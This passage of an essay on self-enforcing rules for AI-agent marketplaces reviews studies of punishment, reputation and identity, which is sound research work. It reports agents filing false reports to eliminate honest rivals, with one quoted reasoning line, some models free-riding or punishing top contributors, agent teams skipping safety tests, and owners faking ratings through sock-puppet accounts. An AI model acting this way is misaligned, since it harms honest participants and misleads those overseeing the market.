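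The reasoning also has to be impersonal, meaning that the same facts give the same result whoever applies the rule. A platform can remove the parties' names before a case is classified, and can let only those with no stake in the outcome classify it, which rules out an operator that earns fees from the sellers. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that if nobody else could reproduce a body's reasoning, buyers would have to consult it about every act, which would be expensive and would reveal their private plans. Language models have made consultation much cheaper, but have not solved the privacy problem. Buyers that can apply the rule themselves need to consult the body only about hard cases.

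Somebody still has to give the final answer in those cases. Hadfield and Weingast call this authoritative stewardship. Their examples include a supreme court and the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, who declared the law while private individuals enforced it. Two rival stewards would be worse than one, even if both were competent, because buyers following different rulings would boycott at different times. The same can happen when a platform replaces its rules and agents are unsure whether the others have switched.

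A single steward has less power than an ordinary operator, though it looks like the weak point that self-enforcement was meant to remove. Its rulings have no effect unless the buyers choose to act on them, so if it starts taking bribes, they can ignore its rulings. But they would then be unable to act together until they agreed on a replacement, so a steward could probably get away with a fair amount of favouritism before anyone left.

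Hadfield and Weingast derive these features partly from the model and partly by conjecture, and they do not prove that each is necessary. They think no set of rules would work in some settings, because the participants' private judgments may differ too much or the transactions may be too complex for anyone to classify consistently. A platform for creative work might be one such setting, since it would be hard to turn "the design is not original enough" into a check that every buyer's agent applied the same way. Such a platform may do better to hold payment until the customer approves the work.

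### Law without a police force in Athens

Hadfield and Weingast cite ancient Athens as a society that achieved a substantial degree of legal order with no specialised enforcement agency. A board of eleven officials ran the prison and carried out executions, but Athens had no public prosecutor and nothing like a modern police force. For many offences, any citizen could bring a case. Several hundred citizens, chosen by lot, heard both sides and voted. The winner of a private suit usually had to collect what the loser owed him without official help, which was much easier if neighbours accepted that he was in the right.

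Several Athenian practices resemble the drafting advice. The city displayed laws on stone where citizens could consult them. After restoring their democracy in 403 BC, the Athenians barred officials from applying unwritten laws, prohibited laws aimed at a single person unless six thousand citizens approved them in a secret ballot, and made laws harder to change than decrees. A citizen deciding whether to support a judgment therefore had some reason to think the same rule would protect him later.

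Athens fits the model less well on published reasoning, because jurors voted without giving reasons and later juries did not have to follow earlier verdicts. Participants may therefore tolerate more uncertainty about future cases than Hadfield and Weingast suspect, as long as one public verdict settles the present case for everyone. For a platform, this suggests that a prompt and final ruling matters more than a perfect rulebook. Athens is also a warning about generality, since its law gave very little protection to enslaved people, whose help the citizens did not need to enforce it.

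### Harmless rules as practice

Some rules appear to do nothing useful, such as those about what to wear at a funeral. Hadfield and several AI researchers have investigated whether such rules help groups enforce the important ones. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to gather coloured berries on a small grid. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error which actions earned points.

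A berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 colours was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it, and each berry the agent collected from then on was worth 1 point. This delay made it hard for the agents to work out which berry had poisoned them. They could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target.

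The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. The second made eating the poisonous berry taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of all the others. An agent that hit a marked offender with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third set added a "silly rule" that made a second, harmless berry colour taboo in the same way. The mark was a perfect common classification, because every agent that could see the offender saw the same mark.

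Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they learned to punish offenders reliably and then to stop eating the forbidden berry. With two, they avoided the poison better still, and late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many colours were forbidden. Some groups with one taboo went back to firing at innocent agents after learning not to, but groups with two did not.

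In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later version of the work, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attribute the benefit of an extra taboo to practice. Enforcing a rule in this game takes skill, because an agent has to spot the mark, get into position and aim. An extra taboo produces more offenders early in training, so agents learn to punish faster, and what they learn carries over to the taboo that matters. Agents can learn to obey only after others have learned to punish, so they also comply sooner.

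The second taboo had a drawback, because every correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. The offender lost more than the punisher gained. In the 2020 experiments, the second taboo raised the total score only in the middle of training, although it continued to reduce poisoning afterwards. The advantage tended to be larger when the grid was more crowded or the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently.

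Today's language models already have the concepts of a rule and a punishment, so they need this kind of practice less. Harmless rules might help them for another reason. Köster and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation in which groups with silly rules that put little burden on members held together better after members lost some confidence in enforcement. Each trivial breach gave members another chance to see whether the group still punished offenders. Where deterrence works, serious breaches are rare, so agents may have little recent evidence that others would punish one.

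A platform could provide that evidence by requiring a standard header on every message and having agents refuse messages without one. It could also stage breaches during a trial period and publish how many agents responded, which would avoid burdening the market with a permanent, pointless rule. The berry experiments don't directly support either idea, because the game marked every offender correctly and awarded 15 points for each correct punishment. On a real platform, a buyer that turns away a dishonest seller usually gets no reward and loses the trade.

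## Giving agents a reason to punish

Suppose the shared pot described earlier has 100 agents instead of four. Each may still pay in up to 10 credits, and the platform still doubles the pot and splits it equally. If one agent pays nothing, it keeps its 10 credits and its share of the pot shrinks by only 0.2, so it gains 9.8. Each of the other 99 agents loses 0.2.

Any agent can punish the holdout, at a cost of 1 credit for every 3 credits removed. Removing 12 credits makes holding out unprofitable and costs the punisher 4. Suppose that one such punishment persuades the holdout to pay in full from then on. The other agents together then gain 19.8 credits in every later round, but the punisher's own share is only 0.2 per round, worth 1.8 today at δ = 0.9. Since this is less than the 4 credits it spent, no agent has a reason to punish alone, even though the group as a whole would gain.

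Second-order free-riding, which means leaving others to pay for punishment, gets worse as groups grow. In the original group of four, a holdout costs each of the others 5 credits a round. An agent that spends 2 credits to take 6 from the holdout therefore gets its money back in the next round, but it would still rather another agent did the punishing.

Selection makes the problem worse because owners who compare earnings will tend to choose agents that pay into the pot but never punish. These agents earn slightly more than agents that also punish.

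### Punishing those who don't punish

An obvious remedy is to punish agents that leave a breach unpunished. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm and simulated one in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation and ran it for much longer in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

In a simulation, twenty simple agents each get a chance to cheat, which earns the cheat 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Each agent knows the probability that any given agent will see it cheat. Agents differ in boldness, which is how much risk of being seen they accept, and in vengefulness, which is the probability that they punish a cheat they have seen. The punisher loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest leave none, with a few random changes. Vengeful agents fall behind those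 that don't punish, and cheating takes over.

Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who saw cheating and did nothing about it. The punisher and the punished agent lost the same amounts as when an agent punished a cheat. The norm against cheating took hold in all five of his runs, each of which lasted 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always held after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

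The norm collapsed because it had made agents so cautious that they cheated only when almost nobody could see. An agent that saw such an act and ignored it would probably go unnoticed too, since the simulation made both equally hard to see. Forgiving agents therefore did slightly better and spread, until bold agents could cheat openly. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in nearly all runs, because agents cheated more often and this kept exposing those that failed to punish.

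Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 points by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for not punishing to a tenth, along with the points an agent lost by imposing it, the norm quickly collapsed. *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication, gave more support to Axelrod's results. It also found that the norm could last even if agents were not equally willing to punish cheats and bystanders, which Galan and Izquierdo had thought unlikely.

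A platform can make failures to punish much easier to see than they were in the simulation by making the punishment a refusal to trade. An agent can then fail to punish only by trading with the offender, and the platform can record that trade. With a fine that any of 100 agents could impose, no agent stands out for not imposing it.

### Enforcement among strangers

In a large market, an agent that has been cheated may never meet the cheat again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that strangers can still sustain cooperation, even if each knows only what has happened to itself. Cheating spreads by contagion, as an agent that has been cheated starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat. Agents stay honest because a single act of cheating would destroy the market they earn from.

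A single faulty agent would destroy it too. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves under fairly general conditions that anonymous players who meet at random cannot sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if some of them may be types that always defect. Any open platform should expect a few agents that always defect.

Recognising partners is not enough to fix this. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), the same two economists let players remember whom they had met, but each player rarely met any particular partner, and cooperation still failed unless partners could talk when they met. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, found that voluntary contributions to a public good also fail in large populations with such defectors, even when players can single out individuals for punishment. The other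 players can keep cooperating among themselves if punishing defectors reduces their own payoffs only slightly, but if it reduces them too much, they do better by behaving like the defectors.

Kandori's other result is more useful to a designer. A community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the labels change according to a systematic rule. Such a rule can make punishment profitable. Suppose a buyer earns 2 credits per period and permanently loses its good standing if it trades with a barred seller. The forbidden trade earns it 2 credits now but risks future income worth 18 at δ = 0.9. If others notice more than about one such trade in nine, the buyer does better to refuse.

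This is Axelrod's metanorm with exclusion in place of fines. It works only if the labels are accurate, agents cannot escape them by changing their names, and the remaining agents act on them.

### Cheap refusals and paid enforcers

Refusing to deal can cost an agent very little. Each buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's model lost 2 by boycotting for a period, because they had nobody else to buy from. If an equally reliable rival charged 10.10 instead of 10, the boycott would cost each buyer 0.10. A buyer that expects the seller to cheat it again will leave for its own sake, even if it doesn't care about the other 499 buyers.

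A seller may cheat only small buyers and treat large ones well, which gives the large ones no selfish reason to leave. It can also cut its price to keep buyers. If the price is 10 and the cost is 4.9, it could take 5 off the price and still make a small profit. Refusing to trade with a cheating seller works best where several sellers offer much the same thing and switching is easy, so a platform that standardises orders and file formats also makes its rules easier to enforce. Refusal works badly against a seller with no close rival, or one whose breaches harm only outsiders.

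A platform can also pay agents to enforce the rules. The holdout in the 100-agent pot loses 12 credits, and its punishers spend 4. If the 12 credits go into a fund instead of disappearing, the fund can repay the 4, add a bonus and still have credits left. The agents in Köster and colleagues' berry game learned to punish under a similar scheme, in which a correct punishment earned them more than they spent on it.

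When bounties succeed and no one breaks the rules, agents that look for breaches earn nothing, so they stop looking and cheating becomes profitable again. The platform therefore has to pay for checks as well as convictions. Bounties also reward false reports, and somebody has to hold the fund and decide which claims to pay, so the system still depends partly on an outside enforcer.

### Punishing only in numbers

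Four agents could split the cost of punishing the holdout by spending 1 credit each. All four have to take part, because three would remove only 9 credits, less than the 9.8 the holdout gains by holding out. Each agent spends 1 credit for a benefit worth 1.8. If they can agree to act only when all four have joined, none of them gains by dropping out.

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) uses this idea to explain how punishment could have evolved among people. In the model, individuals form groups of 18. Those willing to punish first send a signal that lowers their own payoff enough to make bluffing not worthwhile. They punish only if the number of others who signalled reaches a threshold. If it doesn't, they still bear the loss from signalling but avoid a fight they would have no hope of winning.

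Punishers also lose less when there are more of them. In the main version of the model, doubling the number of punishers cuts each one's loss to a quarter, so their total loss halves. Investigating a complaint has a similar advantage, because one agent can do the work and share what it finds, but a boycott does not, because each buyer gives up its own trade however many others join.

Punishers in the model come out ahead only in groups that have exactly enough of them. With fewer, they have wasted their signals, and with more, any one of them could have left the punishing to the others. When cooperation produces twice what members put into it, and members are unrelated, punishers die out if each needs fewer than three others. At higher thresholds, a mixture of punishers and non-punishers can be stable, but so is a population with no punishers. Punishers spread only once they are fairly common,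 unless group members are genetically related, in which case they can spread from very low numbers.

A platform can collect the conditional pledges suggested earlier for boycotts, rather than wait for punishment to evolve, and set the threshold at the number needed to make the breach unprofitable. Agents should be able to pledge only against a target publicly ruled to be in breach, because cheats can organise too. A ring of dishonest sellers, for example, might pledge to refuse any buyer that had reported one of them. McCabe's conclusion is the title of the paper, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*.

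### What language models do when they can punish

All these schemes give a self-interested agent a reason to punish. People often punish without such a reason, but experiments so far offer little evidence that language models do the same.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an economics experiment originally run with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, members could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents could not talk, and the program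 shuffled their names every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Not reported | 1.66 |
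| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded. The ordinary models seem to have cooperated because they were inclined to. None of their agents free-rode, so it is unclear whether such a group could cope with a determined free-rider from outside. The o1-mini agents increasingly withheld contributions to the pot and left the group with sanctions, and some explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

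Punishing more did not help the reasoning models much. The o3-mini agents on the high setting averaged 37 tokens a round. They would have averaged about 47.5 with the same contributions and no punishment, and 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. This was a single run, but Boyd, Gintis and Bowles note that the losses from uncoordinated punishment among people often exceed the gains from the extra cooperation.

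These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. A more recent experiment used small models, so it doesn't settle what the best agents would do either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps they reason about one another.) Four agents played ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every player. Punishment again cost 1 token and removed 3.

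In earlier studies, the option to punish raised people's contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to about 15. With the same option, every Qwen model's final contributions fell, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. One reason may be that the models had less room to improve, since they contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round without punishment.

The agents also showed almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. This could help a designer, since people punished for free-riding often strike back, which makes punishing riskier. But three of the mid-sized models tended to punish the members who had contributed most. Two of them did so from the first round, before they had any punishment to avenge. The largest model mostly punished low contributors.

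Teo cautions that the choice of targets varied a lot with model size and the wording of the instructions, so that finding needs replication. Teo also notes that the software recorded zero punishment when it could not find a number in an agent's answer, so the results may understate how much punishment the agents chose.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result, that punishment and social learning together can produce cooperation across different language models, though some models did better than others. Their agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, without knowing the formula that links their actions to their payoffs. The agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, see how some of the others are doing, and vote on a rule for the group. When the researchers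 tested the set-up with simple rule-based programs, cooperation faded after they switched punishment off. The language models could also vote and learn from each other, so it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation was due to punishment.

### When every agent leaves it to another

An agent may fail to act on a breach even when it has almost nothing to lose by acting. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. In each team, a manager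 divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

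Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained the recommender results less well.

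Group chats, reviews of one another's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote and shared with everyone worked most reliably. The specification alone did not make agents test more, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

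No agent in these teams stood to gain from a breach, and all of them ran on Claude models, so the experiment does not test whether agents will accept a loss to punish a violator. But a market can fail in the same way before any agent has to decide whether to punish. If 500 buyers can all open a suspicious file, each may assume that another has checked it.

### Choosing a method

If agents don't punish of their own accord, a designer should avoid relying on them to fine one another. Language models have done this poorly, and agents in a rule-making experiment described later never proposed it. Most rules work better when they rely on agents refusing to deal with offenders. The platform can leave barred sellers out of search results by default, and any buyer that seeks one out and trades with it can lose its own good standing. Buyers then punish barred sellers without any effort, and can fail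 to punish them only through a deliberate act that leaves a record.

Each complaint also needs a named investigator. The platform could choose one at random from agents with no stake in the case, pay it from forfeited bonds regardless of what it concludes, and publish its findings. An investigator chosen for a single case is harder to improperly influence than a permanent one. Conditional pledges can be reserved for breaches where refusing to deal with the offender is expensive, such as when the offender is a seller with no close rival.

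Training or instructing agents to punish could get enforcement started in a market where nobody would otherwise go first, but the rule would then no longer be self-enforcing. An owner could delete the instruction to avoid the burden of punishing and still benefit from the protection that other owners' agents provide. Training is harder for an owner to undo, but it makes the rule depend on the developer, who acts as an outside enforcer by training agents to punish before they are deployed.

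Agents that always punish also could not withdraw support from a bad rule or from a steward that takes bribes. They would keep boycotting anyone the steward named, and enforce a price-fixing agreement as readily as a ban on fraud. Anyone who could forge a ruling could get them to boycott an honest seller.

If developers do train for this, a narrower disposition would be safer. An agent could check that a ruling has been published and that enough others have pledged to act on it, then join in unless its owner objects. That would overcome the reluctance to go first while still letting owners stop supporting a rule that no longer benefits them.

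## Building identities, records and reports that resist abuse

Agents can refuse to deal with cheats only if they know who the cheats are. In a large market most partners are strangers, and an agent sees only its own deals. Merchants in medieval Europe had the same problem, because a town court could do little about a trader who had sold bad cloth and left. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models one solution, a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay.

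### A judge without force

In the model, traders meet in pairs, and no pair meets twice. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader that cheats an honest partner might earn 7, while the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, neither earns anything. Nobody knows how a partner has treated anyone else, so a trader loses no future business by cheating, and everybody cheats.

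Milgrom and colleagues then add the judge, whom they call the law merchant. Each deal now has five steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. A victim can appeal at its own expense, but only if it paid for a search in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge permanently records any refusal.

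Traders deal honestly only when both have paid for a search and neither has an unpaid judgment. Let Q be the price of a search, T the extra profit from cheating, and D what it costs the cheat to pay the damages. The system holds if

T ≤ D ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)

and if the victim receives enough of D to cover the cost of appealing. The right-hand side is today's value of all later honest trade. Damages have to cancel the profit from cheating, but if they exceed the value of staying in the market, the cheat leaves without paying. Victims then have no reason to appeal, and the judge never hears about the cheating.

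In one of the paper's examples, a search costs a third of a credit, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer, perhaps because the cheat has to sell land to raise the money. At δ = 0.9, later trade is worth 6. The cheat gains 6 by cheating and pays 6 in damages. The victim receives 3 of that, which exactly covers the appeal. Every condition is met exactly. At δ = 0.8, later trade would be worth only 2.7, and the system would fail.

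Each trader pays for a search to protect itself, though the boycotts that searches make possible mostly protect others. A trader that skips the search can't appeal, and its partner knows this and cheats it. A platform could copy this rule by hearing complaints only from buyers that had checked the seller's standing before ordering.

The history behind the model is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues had the Champagne fairs in mind, which dominated European trade around 1200. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The model's logic still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that a market can function without a state.

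### When the judge wants a bribe

The judge can demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to falsely report an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail even if the victim has no way to warn others, provided traders expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later period. A bribe then lets the trader trade for only one more period. The trader does better to refuse, miss one deal and return the next period, so the judge loses a search fee and gains nothing.

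This protection requires a stronger incentive to stay than the rule against cheating does, so a market that only just deters cheating is still open to extortion by its judge. A trader that gives in has no future income left to protect, so it may as well cheat its next partner too. In the example, refusing the bribe is worth 6, the value of later trade. Cheating for 7 and then leaving is worth 6.67 after the search fee, minus the bribe. The trader would therefore pay a bribe of up to 0.67. Extortion is unprofitable at any price only if cheating brings in no more than 6.33.

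Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop the judge from taking bribes to hide a genuine bad record. A trader whose record is hidden can cheat again and share the proceeds with the judge, while the next victim pays for a search that doesn't reveal the earlier cheating. Milgrom and colleagues offer no solution, but letting traders keep their own copies of past judgments would help, because the judge could not then delete one unnoticed.

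### Agents that can change their names

The law merchant's records are useful only if a cheat comes back under the same name. Medieval merchants could not easily change identity because people knew their faces, home towns and relatives in the trade. An AI agent's owner can replace a name that has a bad record, or run a hundred names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, notes that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. Methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human do not work for agents, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are separate.

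A well-regarded agent can also keep its name after its owner sells it to a fraudster or replaces its model with a cheaper one. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that existing trust systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with replaced code. A platform should therefore show any change of owner or model on an agent's record. It could also lower the limit on the agent's orders until the agent has built a history under the new owner or model, although this makes an honest business harder to sell.

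Agents that can take new names are harder to deter. The data-cleaning seller described earlier could gain 10 by cheating and had future income worth 18, so permanent exclusion was enough to keep it honest. If it can buy a new identity for 3 credits and carry on as before, exclusion costs it only 3, so it cheats. In general, let R be everything the seller must spend or give up to regain its old position under a new name. However severely the others punish the old name, the seller loses no more than R. If they notice a breach with probability q, loss of standing deters only breaches that gain qR or less.

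R includes lost time as well as fees. If buyers also gave no work to any new name for its first five periods, the seller would lose a further 7.4 credits of income. Adding the fee brings R to about 10.4, just enough to deter the seller. But honest newcomers lose the same amount, which reduces the value of joining the market from 18 to 7.6 for them. A refundable bond is better for them than a fee because only cheats forfeit it.

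How a platform records breaches also affects how much a cheat loses. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's average score from the depth of the record behind it. A cheat that keeps its name gets a lower score but keeps its long record, whereas one that starts again loses both. If a serious breach appears only as one bad rating among hundreds, the cheat keeps its name and loses very little. A prominent, permanent mark forces it to start again and incur the full R.

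### A registry where names cost almost nothing

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a live registry for ERC-8004, an open standard that gives each agent a very cheap public identity and lets others rate it. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 identities, all of which could be transferred to new owners. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description listing at least one service.

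The registry did not let owners rate their own agents, but it checked only the account address, so an owner could get round the rule by opening another account. One perfect rating, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times what it cost to change its score. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

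To estimate how much of this was manipulation, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers who shared a first funder, who made up between 59% and 91% of all reviewers. Removing the flagged ratings left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base with no ratings. These figures may be too high, because an exchange can fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. The researchers also did not establish that anyone had lost money by trusting a false score. But an honest agent consulting the registry had no good way to tell which praise had been bought.

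Several of the recommendations would suit any platform. The platform should limit the influence of each owner rather than each account, because when accounts are free, an owner can get around a limit by opening more. It should also use the median rating, which a single extreme value can't move far, and require evidence that the reviewer has dealt with the agent.

An attacker can pay itself in a loop and get most of the money back, which weakens proof of payment as evidence. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a rating system built from payments that agents have already made, designed to make such loops expensive. Deposits and identity checks would be simpler, but the paper argues that they cost too much in markets where a typical payment is less than a cent.

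### Tying an agent to someone who cannot disappear

The most direct way to raise R is to link every agent to a person or company that can't easily take on a new identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as the foundation for preventing Sybil attacks. With these links, other agents can see when ten glowing reviews come from ten agents with one owner, and count them as one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding, and divides it into confirming who someone is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. For example, a phone call made by a scammer's agent could carry the identity of the person controlling the agent.

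*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller system. Each agent would have a persistent identifier that works across platforms, with a cryptographic key for signing its messages and transactions. Its reputation would consist of signed credentials. For instance, a marketplace could issue a seller a certificate after a successful sale. Later buyers could check that the certificate was genuine and decide whether they trusted the marketplace that issued it. Regulators could revoke credentials and might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Tamper-proof records of agents' actions would help investigators find out who was responsible when something went wrong.

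A seller that holds its own credentials will show its certificates for good work and hide its breaches. A buyer who sees forty certificates doesn't know whether the seller completed forty orders or four hundred. The law merchant avoided this problem because the buyer asked the judge, and the seller had no control over the answer. A credential system needs something similar, such as a public list of revoked credentials or a certificate of good standing that expires every week unless the issuer renews it.

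Persistent records also expose the people behind the agents. A rival that can read every order a company's agents have placed can work out what the company is planning. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. They also want to make an agent's transactions hard to link over time, but this conflicts with enforcement if it goes too far, because agents can't shun a seller for past fraud if they can't link the fraud to that seller.

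One compromise, based on the law merchant, is to tell a buyer only whether the seller, or anyone who shares its owner, has an unpaid judgment, rather than revealing the seller's whole history. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle do this without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* offers a less technical option, in which only authorised parties can see the owner's identity, for example when a victim takes legal action. Either way, some organisation has to verify owners, and a leak or a corrupt employee there could expose them all.

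Verification also keeps some people out. An owner who lacks accepted documents, or lives in a country the verifier does not serve, may be unable to register honest agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss proof of personhood, which shows that a unique human stands behind an account, as a way to protect schemes that give every person a share of something. One method uses an iris scan, which some users will object to. Another relies on connections to people already verified, which some users won't have. Neither method shows whether an agent does good work.

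A platform can vary the proof it demands from deal to deal. Tomašev and colleagues would give disposable agents simple identifiers that need no registration, and reserve more secure ones for high-value agents. The platform could use the ceiling on deterrence to decide which orders require more proof. If a new name costs 3 credits and the other agents notice every breach, an unverified seller can safely handle an order on which it could steal up to 3 credits. If they notice only half of breaches, the limit falls to 1.5. Owners who want larger orders can post a bond or verify their identity, and everyone else can still take smaller ones.

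Identifying an agent's owner doesn't guarantee that a victim gets its money back. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no country has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that no technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation from a person to an agent and to any agents it hires. This matters less for a boycott, because the other agents don't need to wait for a court before refusing to deal with everything the owner runs.

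### When agents report one another

Agents can attach a record to a reliable identity, but the record's contents still depend on what agents report. In the model, the law merchant always ruled correctly and victims never lied. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when some agents lie. They ran three simulated environments, each with written rules adapted from real policies.

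- **Social media marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked. The rules banned deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
- **Chatbot competition.** Between 16 and 64 agents met in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules banned harmful content, scams and breaches of privacy.
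- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish, which collapsed if the stock fell below 100. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and agents could send private messages and report one another. In every run, half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made some agents bad by training them on bad advice and insecure computer code, which had nothing to do with the three environments, and others by instructing them to win at all costs. There were three versions of these instructions. The mildest did not mention reports, the next hinted at using them to remove rivals, and the strongest explicitly told agents to do so. The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model far weaker than the best of December 2026.

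At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported, and that agent earned nothing from then on. The agents trained on bad data broke the rules more often than the good ones, as expected. They also filed false reports, though nothing in their training or instructions had suggested it. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition." In the marketing and chatbot environments, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The same pattern appeared with GPT-OSS-120B, another open model.

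In the fishing environment, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what the agents stood to gain. A marketer benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most from the removal of whoever is emptying the lake. So even selfish agents may have a reason to report honestly when a rule protects something all the participants need. But agents instructed to win at all costs reported one another so freely that most agents were gone within three rounds.

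The number of competitors made no clear difference to the rate of false reports, but agents trained on 20,000 examples of bad data filed more false reports than those trained on 10,000.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the original system with four alternatives:

1. **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. **Checked** asks a small language model to compare the target's last three rounds of activity with the rules. It removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
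3. **Backfire** does the same, but also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
4. **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion total for the target, and the model checks the target once the total reaches 0.67.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report does more damage to the reporter's reputation than the last.

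Under EscRepVote, an agent with v upheld reports and f rejected reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k·(1 + 2 + … + f))

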